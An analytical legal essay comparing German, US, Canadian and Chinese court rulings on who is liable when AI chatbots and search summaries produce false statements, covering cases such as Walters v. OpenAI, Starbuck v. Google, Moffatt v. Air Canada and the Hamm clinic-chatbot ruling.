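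The unfair-competition claim failed because a perfume seller and a search engine are not competitors. Google might have been liable for promoting the makers of imitations, who do compete with the claimant. But it had no contract with them over the AI texts and received no payment for the links, so any benefit to them was only a side effect.

Even if the perfume company had won, the Berlin court could not have granted the EU-wide ban it asked for. Under the EU's trademark regulation, a court outside the defendant's home state can only rule on infringements in its own country, and Google's European company is based in Ireland. The Munich judges, who refused to limit their order to Germany, applied a different regulation. The Berlin court set the value in dispute at €150,000, fifteen times the Hamburg figure, and ordered the perfume company to pay the costs. The decision was open to appeal,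 but no appeal had become public by early December 2026.

### How far Berlin contradicts Munich

Commentators disagree about whether the Berlin and Munich rulings contradict each other. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reported that the courts reached opposite conclusions, and the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes "markedly different views" of the search operator's role. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) calls the decisions "not necessarily contradictory".

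The results are compatible. A newspaper that prints an article on cheap alternatives to a famous perfume makes its own statement, and it would be liable if the article falsely called a shop a fraud, but it does not use the perfume's trademark to sell anything. Google could likewise have authored both AI texts, and so be liable in Munich, without having infringed a trademark in Berlin.

The facts also differed. The worst accusations in the Munich case appeared in none of the linked pages, whereas the Berlin texts largely matched the search results below them. SKW Schwarz concludes that a developer is more likely to be liable as the author the further an output departs from its sources and the more it evaluates them. This is sensible advice for developers, but it does not reconcile everything the judges wrote. The Munich order also covers accusations that had some basis in online reviews, and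 the Berlin judges would have regarded the text as a mere summary even if the AI had not explicitly cited its sources.

The Munich and Berlin courts disagree mainly about how users understand AI Overviews and who controls them. The Munich court found that the average user reads an AI Overview as Google's answer and that Google alone can influence the algorithms. The Berlin court found that the average user sees a digest of other people's websites and that Google has no decisive influence on the content. Neither finding depends much on trademark law, so the courts would probably also disagree about an AI Overview that faithfully repeats a false accusation from a real website, and Google could cite the Berlin judgment in its defence.

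An earlier Munich ruling differs from the Berlin ruling on who controls AI outputs. In November 2025 another chamber of the Munich court decided a copyright suit that GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, had brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA's lawyers had typed simple prompts, such as a request for the words of a named song, and the chatbot had reproduced recognisable parts of the lyrics. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) rejects OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for these outputs, because OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, while the prompts had specified none of the content. The judges added that responsibility might shift to a user who deliberately provokes an infringing output. Unlike Google in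 the Berlin case, OpenAI could not point to a website as the source, since the chatbot had produced the lyrics without searching the web. An appeal has gone to Munich's Higher Regional Court.

The law professors Jan Oster and Christoph Busch also agree with the Munich court. In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (2026), an opinion for Germany's media regulators, they argue that an AI answer is normally the provider's own content even when it only condenses a real source. If an AI reduces a scholar's article to bullet points, for example, the scholar did not write them and may well disagree with them. Oster and Busch make an exception where users can clearly see that the system is only reproducing someone else's words, as in a marked quotation. They also cite a Kiel ruling that a company could not disown false business information after deliberately using AI to answer its users'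 queries.

Grünecker prefers the Berlin view, partly because the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content does not treat providers as the authors of every output. This is weak support, since a transparency code does not have to settle who is liable for a false accusation. The firm's more serious practical concern, which TCI Law shares, is that strict liability for outputs would lead providers to suppress too much.

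Even if other courts agree that Google is the author, they may require a complaint before it has to act, as the Federal Court of Justice did for autocomplete. Grünecker thinks the duty to check an output after a complaint may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship. The rulings do not conflict on that duty. The perfume company had expressly told the Berlin judges that its case was not about a failure to act after notice, so they had no reason to consider it.

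Google can also comply with both rulings. The Berlin court only declined to impose a ban, so Google remains free to check its summaries as strictly as the Munich court requires. The Berlin reasoning would give developers real relief only if courts applied it to false statements about people or businesses. In such a case almost four months after the Berlin decision, the Aachen court followed Munich instead.

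## United States: defamation suits over AI statements

German judges have mostly asked whose statement an AI output is, while American judges have paid more attention to the company's state of mind, the reader's reaction and the harm done. By June 2026 the law professor Eugene Volokh had counted nine defamation claims over AI outputs in American courts, according to *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a post on his legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. OpenAI won the first, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. Several later claimants have stronger evidence than Walters had, but their cases are still early.

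### What a claimant must prove

State law governs defamation in the United States. The details vary by state, but a plaintiff must generally show a false and damaging statement of fact, its communication to someone other than the plaintiff (called publication), fault, and usually harm. One reader is enough for publication, so an AI's answer in a private chat can count.

The rules on proving harm vary by state. The Delaware judge Adams (2026) compares Delaware and Tennessee in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Under Delaware's doctrine of defamation per se, a claimant does not have to prove specific losses for certain serious kinds of accusation. Tennessee has no such doctrine, but its courts accept evidence of humiliation or emotional distress from a claimant who lost no money.

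Private persons must generally prove at least negligence, which in Georgia means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher with the usual skill and experience would have taken. Public figures, such as politicians and well-known broadcasters, must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was. The US Supreme Court derived this rule from the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), so no state can relax it. Public figures also need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

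### Fault when no employee wrote the words

Adams notes that a claimant suing an organisation must trace actual malice to the people in it who were responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, the claimant can question the reporter and the editor about what they knew. Tracing malice is harder with a chatbot, because nobody at OpenAI or Google writes its answers, and normally nobody there reads them before the user does. The engineers know that their system sometimes invents things, but not that it is about to invent an embezzlement charge against a particular radio host.

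Volokh proposes looking at what the company did after somebody complained. On this argument, the knowledge that counts is the company's, so a court need not decide whether software can know anything. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) applies this idea to a suit against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. If Google's managers and lawyers learned that its AI was producing certain falsehoods about Starbuck, and Google kept producing them, a court might find that Google knew the statements were false or was reckless about them.

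The argument is strongest when the complaint is specific and comes with evidence. A complaint without evidence shows only that somebody disputes the statement, and people also dispute true statements. To find recklessness, American courts require that the defendant seriously doubted the statement, so a failure to investigate is not enough by itself. AI outputs also vary, so a company may suppress one false accusation and the system may then generate a different one. Judges have not settled whether a warning about the first makes the company reckless about the second.

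Private persons can prove fault more easily than public figures, because a company may be negligent if it ignores a detailed complaint, even if nobody there doubted the output. If courts accept Volokh's argument, developers will need staff to check specific complaints, much as they would under the narrower reading of the Munich judgment.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had sued the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl first pasted in passages of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet, but after further attempts it produced a summary. According to this summary, the case was about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer, whom it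 named as Mark Walters. Walters was a radio host, and the lawsuit contained no accusations against him.

Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had a copy of the real complaint. Within about an hour and a half he had established that the accusation was false, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

The court at first refused to dismiss the suit and gave no explanation, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The parties then went through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence and make witnesses available for questioning. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, ending the case without a trial because the evidence could not support a win for the plaintiff. She gave three independent grounds.

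Cason's first ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of actual facts. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link. When he asked for news reports, it added that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the foundation sued. OpenAI's terms also warned that answers might be wrong, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Cason also relied on the fact that Riehl did not believe the output. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, she concluded that a statement could not have defamed Walters if its reader did not believe it.

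Walters had objected in advance to this use of warnings. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes his brief, which compares OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". The comparison has some force, since adding that a damaging rumour may be untrue does not normally protect the person who spreads it. But it fits Riehl's conversation badly, because besides a general disclaimer he had received a specific warning that the system could not read the document it went on to summarise. Someone who reads a confidently worded AI answer above a list of search results has had no such warning.

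The second ground was fault. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false outputs, and Walters did not rebut this. He argued instead that releasing a product known to invent facts was negligent. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake its model made, however careful the developer was. That would be strict liability, whereas Georgia law requires negligence.

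Cason also found that Walters, who had said his programme drew 1.2 million users for every 15-minute segment, was a public figure, at least on gun rights. Walters therefore had to prove actual malice. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) quotes the ruling's finding that he had no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" the output would probably be false. General awareness that ChatGPT makes mistakes was not enough without evidence about this particular output. Volokh's argument did not help Walters, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

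The third ground concerned harm. Walters admitted under questioning that the output had not damaged him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual losses. He argued that the court should presume harm from a false accusation of crime, but his admission rebutted that presumption. Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had not requested a correction.

AEI, a Washington think tank, welcomes the outcome because it encourages developers to warn users and to reduce errors. But adding a warning is far cheaper than making a model more accurate, and if a warning were always enough, developers would have little legal reason to improve accuracy. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, writes on his blog that if such disclaimers defeat liability, this whole kind of lawsuit is finished. He also doubts that industry standards are a good measure of care, since OpenAI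 is large enough to set them for itself while a smaller developer may struggle to meet them.

Goldman considers the suit so weak that other courts can learn little from it, which seems right. The claimant had suffered no damage, the only known reader did not believe the statement, and nobody rebutted the defendant's expert. The ruling also came from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges. Later defendants will probably find the rejection of strict liability most useful, because it did not depend on what Riehl knew.

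### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck's dispute with Google began in December 2023, when he learned that its chatbot Bard was linking him to a well-known white supremacist. He complained on X and tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini, that month. Starbuck says in his legal complaint that the falsehoods continued and that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

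Starbuck sued Google in Delaware that October over 22 outputs, all produced after the second letter. They included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google has not argued that any of these claims are true. It moved to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or harm. Judge Meghan Adams denied the motion on 24 July 2026.

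Her decision depended heavily on the stage of the case. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could add up to a valid claim. Delaware requires only that the claim be possible, a lower threshold than the plausibility that federal courts require. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a summary of a July 2026 interview with Volokh, calls the state's rules "unusually permissive".

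Starbuck named nobody who had received the 22 outputs. To show publication, he described two people who had approached him about similar statements, and he cited an alleged output from Google's AI that put the number of users who had received falsehoods about him at 2,843,917. Google argued that he could not accuse its AI of constant fabrication and also rely on this figure. Adams replied that to disregard the figure she would have to assume the AI's outputs were never true, and at this stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour.

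She treated a second alleged confession the same way. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational, but without evidence she would not rule out that the AI could examine its own design and had reported it accurately. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes this as a chatbot allegedly informing on its maker. Such confessions are weak evidence. A chatbot can produce a plausible account of its design, or an exact number of users, without access to records of either, and a user's questions can steer it towards the answer the user wants. Google's internal documents would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

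His strongest allegation follows Volokh's argument. Adams had not seen the two letters, but she accepted that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the AI's outputs, and that Google might have been able to correct the outputs but did not. Google objected that its engineers learn nothing from a letter sent to its lawyers. She was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for policing outputs, and observed that managing such a system is a team effort. If later judges agree, developers will find it hard to protect themselves by keeping complaints away from their engineers.

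Google relied on *Walters* for both publication and actual malice. Adams distinguished it mainly because Cason had ruled after discovery, when she knew which warnings Riehl had seen and how he understood them. Starbuck's complaint did not mention Google's warnings, so Adams could not tell how prominent they were or who had read them. She also noted that Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the statement, as long as a reader would understand it as defamatory. Riehl's disbelief would therefore have helped OpenAI less in Delaware. Starbuck's stated fears of violence against himself and his family were enough for the harm element, even under Tennessee law, which Google wanted the court to apply.

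The ruling does not establish that Google defamed anyone. Google had accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question. She left the effect of warnings for later, and Google did not raise Section 230. Starbuck still has to identify real readers, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two people who approached him would probably have to testify. He must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Surviving a motion to dismiss may mean little, since the plaintiff in *Walters* also did so and then lost on all three grounds.

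Press coverage has made it unclear which statements are at issue. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google could be liable for Bard's remarks about the white supremacist. Adams treats those remarks only as background that may show what Google knew, because all 22 outputs in the claim date from 2025.

### Wolf River Electric and other pending suits

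Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, can point to lost business. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers said they had seen claims on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices and that it had settled, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government had ever sued the company. In its complaint, filed in March 2025, the company says that none of the many sources Google's AI Overview cited contained the accusation.

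Wolf River can point to individual losses, including a $150,000 contract that a customer allegedly cancelled because of what Google showed, even after Wolf River's chief executive had explained that it was false. The company put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google will presumably dispute how many customers left because of an AI Overview. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. If it is not a public figure, it would need to prove only negligence. At least some readers also evidently believed the statement.

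The courts have so far dealt with where to hear the case. In June 2025 Google tried to move it to federal court, where large companies often prefer to defend themselves, but it had missed the deadline of 30 days after receiving a letter in March that stated the damages. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. No ruling on liability had become public by early December.

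James Keene's suit against Google in Illinois has got further. Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, says that in May 2025 Google's AI described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a federal judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026. Claims about false AI Overviews can therefore also proceed in federal court, where the test is stricter than Delaware's. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them. If he proves this, his case may be a clearer test of Volokh's argument than Starbuck's, which also involves the chatbot's confessions.

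The two newest suits in Volokh's count are about exaggeration. Sergii Grybniak had settled a case with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over an unregistered sale of crypto tokens. The SEC had accused him of fraud, but no court found that he had committed it. He says that AI systems from Google and xAI told users that a federal court had found he committed fraud, and kept saying so after he complained. Newspapers often face claims of this kind, so judges have plenty of case law to apply. Developers also have less room to argue that such an error was unforeseeable, because they can compare the AI system's summary with the court documents.

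### Arbitration and settlement

Some disputes end without clarifying the law for other developers. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, the claimant complained that Microsoft's AI-assisted search had merged information about him with a document about a man with a similar name. A federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration, where an arbitrator decides instead of a judge, usually in private. Companies normally require arbitration through their terms of use, which bind people who accepted them but typically not people who never used the product.

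Starbuck settled his earlier suit against Meta in August 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the company was liable. Meta's AI had falsely claimed that he pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and he sought more than $5 million, according to The Texas Lawbook.

A settlement can still change a company's behaviour, since a developer that has paid one claimant may take the next complaint more seriously. But it produces no judicial reasoning for other companies to study. If the strongest claims tend to settle, the published rulings will also make American law look more favourable to developers than their lawyers believe it is.

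### Section 230 and Bouck v. Meta

Section 230, the statute that shields online services from liability for other people's information, could in principle end many of these suits before a court considers fault. The statute does not protect a service from liability for content it was even partly responsible for creating or developing. Whether an AI output is the developer's creation therefore also matters in the United States, though a claimant who wins that argument must still prove the other elements of defamation.

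*Bouck v. Meta* tested whether Section 230 covers AI-written advertising. The claimants had lost money in a "pump and dump" scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings. The fraudsters had advertised on Facebook and Instagram and, according to the complaint, used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates further text and images from an advertiser's message. On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for Northern California held that Section 230 did not protect Meta if this was true. He reasoned that Meta had itself created the new wording, even though the fraudsters had inspired it.

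On the same day, Seeborg reached the opposite result in *Suddeth v. Meta*, a companion case about similar frauds. The claimants complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, but did not allege to the same degree that Meta had helped write them. He held that Section 230 covered the distribution of other people's content. The two decisions give developers a fairly clear line between showing a fraudulent advertisement to more people and writing part of it.

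Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* suggests that one could read *Bouck* as leaving Section 230 little role for generative AI. On that reading, the statute would protect an output that repeats existing material word for word, but not one that contains something new. Volokh goes further and argues that the statute doesn't protect AI-generated content at all. On either view, Google could not use Section 230 to defend an AI Overview that invents a lawsuit. Goldman's reading is harder to apply to a summary that faithfully condenses a false article, because the summary repeats an existing accusation in new words.

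The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter set out the argument that generative advertising tools are neutral. Courts have protected services that suggest keywords to advertisers or help them reach a larger audience, even when some advertisers abuse them. A generative tool also depends on what the user enters, and it works the same way for honest advertisers and fraudsters. By that logic, the fraudster is responsible for the fraud, and Meta only supplied the tool.

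This argument is most persuasive when the user supplied the lie. If a fraudster asks for an advertisement that promises impossible returns, the tool may only make the same promise catchier. The argument is much less persuasive when a chatbot invents a criminal conviction in reply to a neutral question, because the user has contributed nothing false. Seeborg's own example is somewhere in between. He imagined a fraudster requesting an advertisement about huge weekly returns and the tool adding a promise of a "proven system". The added words make the fraud more convincing, but the fraudster had already chosen the central falsehood.

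Baran and colleagues also criticise Seeborg for calling Meta the creator of the advertisements, when he could have denied it protection just for contributing materially to them. A company that helps a fraudster is normally liable only if it knew about the fraud, whereas the creator of a false advertisement can be liable under some laws without that knowledge.

Seeborg also considered what a company knows when software reviews its advertisements. He thought even a quick look at the advertisements should have aroused suspicion. Meta answered that its review was automated, so nobody had looked. Seeborg found this answer "confounding" because Meta had chosen to automate the review. Goldman thinks the judge treated a difficult question about machine knowledge superficially. Seeborg's reasoning would still help defamation claimants if other courts adopted it, because a developer could no longer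 defend itself just by showing that no employee had read the output.

The March ruling has limited authority, however, because it took the claimants' allegations as true. Meta then used the ruling to argue that if it had helped to write the advertisements, the suit was about its own false statements in connection with buying shares. A 1998 federal statute bars many suits of that kind under state law. Seeborg accepted this argument and dismissed the case on 11 June 2026. In July another judge of the same court dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. Meta therefore won the case without having to show that its tool was neutral, even though it had lost the argument about Section 230.

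### Why interim injunctions are harder to get than in Germany

American courts presume that an order forbidding speech before a final ruling on whether it is unlawful, known as a "prior restraint", violates the First Amendment. A claimant who wants a false statement removed before trial must overcome this presumption, an obstacle that hardly exists in Germany. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had shut down a newspaper as scandalous and defamatory. The reasoning behind the presumption is that a judge with incomplete evidence may silence a true statement, whereas damages can later compensate someone harmed by a false one.

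To get interim relief, an applicant must ordinarily also show clearly that they are likely to win and that they will suffer harm in the meantime that money cannot repair. A public figure would therefore need persuasive evidence of actual malice before discovery. In Munich, by contrast, the publishers did not have to prove fault, and Google had to prove that most of the accusations were true.

Some American courts will order a defendant not to repeat a statement found defamatory at trial. The California Supreme Court approved this kind of order in 2007. Such an order would be difficult to word for a generative system. The developer could easily filter out an exact sentence, but the system might express the same accusation in other words. An order broad enough to cover every version could also suppress lawful criticism.

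Developers cannot be certain that the First Amendment protects AI outputs. In the litigation over the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat the chatbot's words as speech at that stage of the case. If higher courts took the same view, the rule against prior restraints would protect developers much less in these suits, although plaintiffs would still have to meet the ordinary test for interim relief. For now, a developer can usually leave a disputed feature running while it defends itself. Keene alleges that Google's false statements about him began in May 2025 and were still appearing 16 months later, a year after his case had reached federal court.

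## Chatbots that misinform users: rulings in Canada, Germany and China

A false AI output can harm the person who asked for it as well as the person it describes. A passenger may buy the wrong ticket, or a patient may choose a doctor because of a qualification the doctor does not have. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made an airline pay for such an error, and in 2026 a German court ordered a beauty clinic not to repeat one. In December 2025 a Chinese court dismissed a user's claim against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot. Much of the difference between these rulings comes from who ran the chatbot, what the user asked it and whether anyone lost money.

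### Air Canada's chatbot and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounted fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it did not accept requests made after the trip.

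Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the discount on 17 November, the day before flying home. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

Moffatt then claimed $880, without a lawyer, before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body that decides small disputes quickly and informally. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which can arise when a seller carelessly misleads a customer. The claimant must prove five things:

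- The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
- The defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- The defendant made the statement negligently.
- The claimant reasonably relied on it.
- This reliance caused the claimant a loss.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found all five elements of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since a customer cannot know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. Rivers also believed that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

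The tribunal member's reasoning on negligence is the least developed part of the decision. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but did not explain what would have been enough, such as testing the chatbot or regularly comparing its answers with the airline's policies. He could easily leave this out because Air Canada provided no information about the chatbot. In effect, he treated the error itself as sufficient proof of negligence. A company that could show how it tested its chatbot might do better, even before the same tribunal.

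Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline may not have meant that, but its argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had been talking to a person, because companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there.

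The airline also relied on the terms of its contract with passengers, but did not submit them. The decision therefore leaves open whether a company could use its terms and conditions to exclude liability for chatbot errors.

Rivers awarded $650.88, the difference between what he thought Moffatt had paid and what the discounted tickets would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages calculation contains two $10 errors. The two ticket prices add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and one of the discounted fares should be $10 lower. By the tribunal's own method, Moffatt should have received $670.88 in damages.

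### A small tribunal with a large audience

The tribunal is not a court, and its decisions do not bind courts. It can hear most small claims of up to $5,000. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024), a law firm's commentary, compares it to Ontario's Small Claims Court. Moffatt could have enforced the order only through the Provincial Court.

British Columbia's Supreme Court can also review the tribunal's decisions, as it did in *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025). The Civil Resolution Tribunal's notice, *BC Court Decision on the CRT’s Jurisdiction Over Flight-related Disputes*, explains that claims about delays, cancellations and denied boarding must now go to a federal transport agency, although a passengers' group has appealed. Moffatt's complaint about misleading fare information is in none of these categories, but an airline facing a similar claim today might still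 argue that the tribunal has no jurisdiction.

Despite its low rank, *Moffatt* became known well beyond Canada. The Washington Post and the BBC both covered it, according to Business Law Today. More than two years later, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) used it to introduce the same question under South African law.

Lawyers in other countries can easily adopt the reasoning because the principle behind it is old. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, points out that courts had already applied the same principle to programmed computers. He cites a Hong Kong court that considered whether people remain responsible for what their tools do, and drew on an earlier judgment from British Columbia. *Moffatt* may have been the first decision to extend the principle to a chatbot's answers, but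 lawyers elsewhere do not need Canadian authority to accept it.

The decision offers less guidance on modern AI systems. Moffatt's conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot probably chose from prepared answers. An airline can check prepared answers in advance and know what customers will read, which it cannot do with a system that writes each reply anew.

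Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*. Kiplinger's *Yes, Air Canada Must Pay A Partial Refund For Its Chatbot Error* reported that by 20 February 2024, six days after the decision, the airline's website no longer appeared to have a chatbot. Rivers had ordered only a payment, not the chatbot's removal. The airline had known about the misleading answer for a year, so it may have removed the chatbot earlier or for other reasons.

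### What Canadian courts have been asked since

No Canadian court has yet decided whether the developer of a chatbot is liable to a deployer's customer. In *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, the litigator Meghan Bridges describes how the issue could arise. An airline sued by a passenger might discover that the AI product it bought was defective and bring the developer into the case to recover its losses. The passenger would then want to sue the developer too, but would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care to someone who had never bought anything from it.

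A suit by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac could have clarified a developer's liability to the people its AI describes. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, cancelled one of his concerts after reading a Google AI Overview. The summary falsely listed him as convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child online, and as being on the national sex offender registry. The community later apologised publicly. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026.

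His evidence was stronger than that of Mark Walters, the radio host who lost to OpenAI in Georgia, because at least one reader had believed the output and acted on it. His lawyers argued that Google was liable for the "foreseeable republication" of the accusations, as the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reported when he filed the claim. They also argued that Google was liable for the AI Overview's "defective design", because it should have known that the system could produce false information. This second theory treats an AI system as a defective product, like a car with faulty brakes, an approach the Chinese judges rejected.

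The Ontario court never considered either theory. MacIsaac ended the suit on 29 July 2026 with a notice that gave no reason, and neither he nor Google answered Eli Ridder's questions for *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). Either a settlement or the cost of suing Google could explain the withdrawal.

After a school shooting in February 2026, the province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The province accused OpenAI's leadership of rejecting an internal recommendation to tell the police about the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. The case concerns how OpenAI handled a user's messages, not a false answer. But if even a Canadian government prefers the developer's home courts, Canadian judges will get fewer chances to develop their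 own law on AI outputs.

### Germany: the clinic whose chatbot invented specialists

The German chatbot belonged to Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen that offers cosmetic treatments such as Botox injections. The company's managing directors are two doctors who appear on television and social media as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered "yes", praised their expertise and offered an appointment. In reply to further questions it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments".

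A medical specialist in Germany (*Facharzt*) has completed recognised further training in a field and passed an examination. Neither doctor had done so, and the last two titles do not exist.

A regional consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent Aesthetify a warning a week later. The company immediately switched the chatbot off. It then added an instruction to answer neutrally when users asked about specialists and a filter that suppressed the word *Facharzt*. But it refused to sign a penalty-backed promise that the false statements would not recur. The association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on every point.

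The claim rested on Section 5 of Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading business practices that may lead consumers to decisions they would not otherwise make. The section expressly covers false information about a trader's qualifications. The false statements flattered the two doctors, so they were not defamatory, but they could lead patients to choose a practitioner for training he did not have.

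The association did not have to find such a patient, because German law lets officially listed consumer associations sue to stop breaches of consumer protection rules without showing that any particular person suffered a loss. This matters for chatbots because their errors often cost each user too little to justify a lawsuit. Few people would pursue an airline for over a year for $880, as Moffatt did. The association asked only for an injunction and €260 towards the cost of its warning, so a patient who wanted compensation would have to bring a separate claim.

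Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the case began in a higher court because the statute on such collective claims sends them directly to the Higher Regional Court for the defendant's district. The judgment also followed full proceedings, unlike the interim rulings from Munich, Hamburg, Frankfurt and Berlin. It should therefore carry more weight with other German judges than any of those rulings, at least in unfair-competition cases.

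### Why the clinic answered for its chatbot

Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its own conduct. It said the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so no human had decided what it would write. The company also said that an outside contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own texts, which contained nothing false about the doctors' training.

The Hamm judges replied that a company can also act through software. They relied on a 2021 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice attributed automatically generated contracts to the company offering the service. The program in that case assembled passages that people had written in advance. The Hamm judges recognised that a chatbot may work differently but did not think this mattered, because no person decides on the individual result in either case.

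The judges held Aesthetify responsible because it had put the chatbot on its website and could determine how it communicated with patients. They took the fix as proof of this control, since a short instruction and a word filter had been enough to stop the false answers. A contractor's involvement made no difference, because the Unfair Competition Act holds companies responsible for those who act on their behalf.

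The repair is weaker evidence of earlier control than the judges suggest, because it shows that Aesthetify could suppress an error it already knew about, but not that it could have foreseen the error. A company might also hesitate to fix its chatbot quickly if judges treat the fix as proof of earlier control. That incentive is small, though, since leaving a false statement online would make an injunction even more likely.

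The judges gave a second answer that does not depend on the repair. They said that even if Aesthetify were liable only for failing to take reasonable precautions, it should have expected patients to ask about the doctors' qualifications. Botched cosmetic procedures had been in the news for years, and the clinic advertised the specialist titles of its other doctors. This reasoning is convincing for such an obvious question, but it would be harder to apply to an unusual one that even a careful company would not have thought to test.

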